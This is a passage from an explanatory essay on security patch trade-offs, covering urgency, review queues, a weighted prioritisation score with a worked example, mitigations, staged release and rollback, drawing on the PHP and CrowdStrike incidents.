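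A flaw that no one is known to be exploiting is the hardest to judge, because that may change. Several teams found the PHP flaws within months of each other once they had good AI tools, and whoever attacked Amazon's decoy on 17 October had either found them too or obtained the details. A flaw that seemed safe to leave for a month in 2024 may now need a fix within days. Publishing the fix also raises the daily chance of attack, so users may need to install it quickly even when maintainers had time to prepare it.

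Review falls well short of catching every fault. If a patch waits six days in a queue before a maintainer reads it for an hour, the six days of waiting do not improve the patch. Projects can shorten the wait without reducing review, for example by putting exploited flaws at the front of the queue.

### Ways to buy time

Czarniak proposes a score for deciding which flaws to fix first. It combines three marks, each out of 100, for the flaw's severity, the importance and exposure of the affected system, and how much attackers are using the flaw. In Czarniak's example, severity counts for 20% of the total and the other two for 40% each. Suppose the Lantern flaw has a severity of 75 and a public proof of concept, which gives it 75 for attacker use. On a public website that holds customer data, where the system mark is 100, it would score 0.2 × 75 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 85. On an internal system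 with no sensitive data, where the system mark is 25, it would score 55.

This is a sensible way to estimate the harm caused by waiting, but the score leaves out what the patch might break, so a ventilator and a website could get the same deadline. Czarniak allows exceptions if somebody formally accepts the risk, and a hospital would probably need many.

A temporary mitigation can lower the chance of attack while a patch is under review. Czarniak recommends filtering incoming traffic for malformed requests and dividing internal networks so that a break-in can't spread. A website that uses Lantern could refuse pictures with captions until a patch arrives. During the PHP emergency, people suggested blocking certain file uploads and turning off a related feature, but a PHP core developer warned that only patching would work. Mitigations can be incomplete for the same reasons as patches, and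 people write them more hurriedly. Taking a website offline is more reliable, but it causes the outage that a bad patch might have caused.

A staged release would probably have limited CrowdStrike's failure to a small group of customers, but staging a security fix also lets attackers study it before most users have it. PHP's developers tried to avoid this by first giving the fix privately to the biggest hosting companies. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks this worked despite the leaks and probably saved many servers, but also credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Giving a fix to more companies in advance protects more users on release day but also makes an early leak more likely.

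Quick rollback helps only while the affected computers still work. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, but machines that kept crashing couldn't receive the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Rollback doesn't help with an incomplete fix either, so Roundcube's users needed another fix each time.
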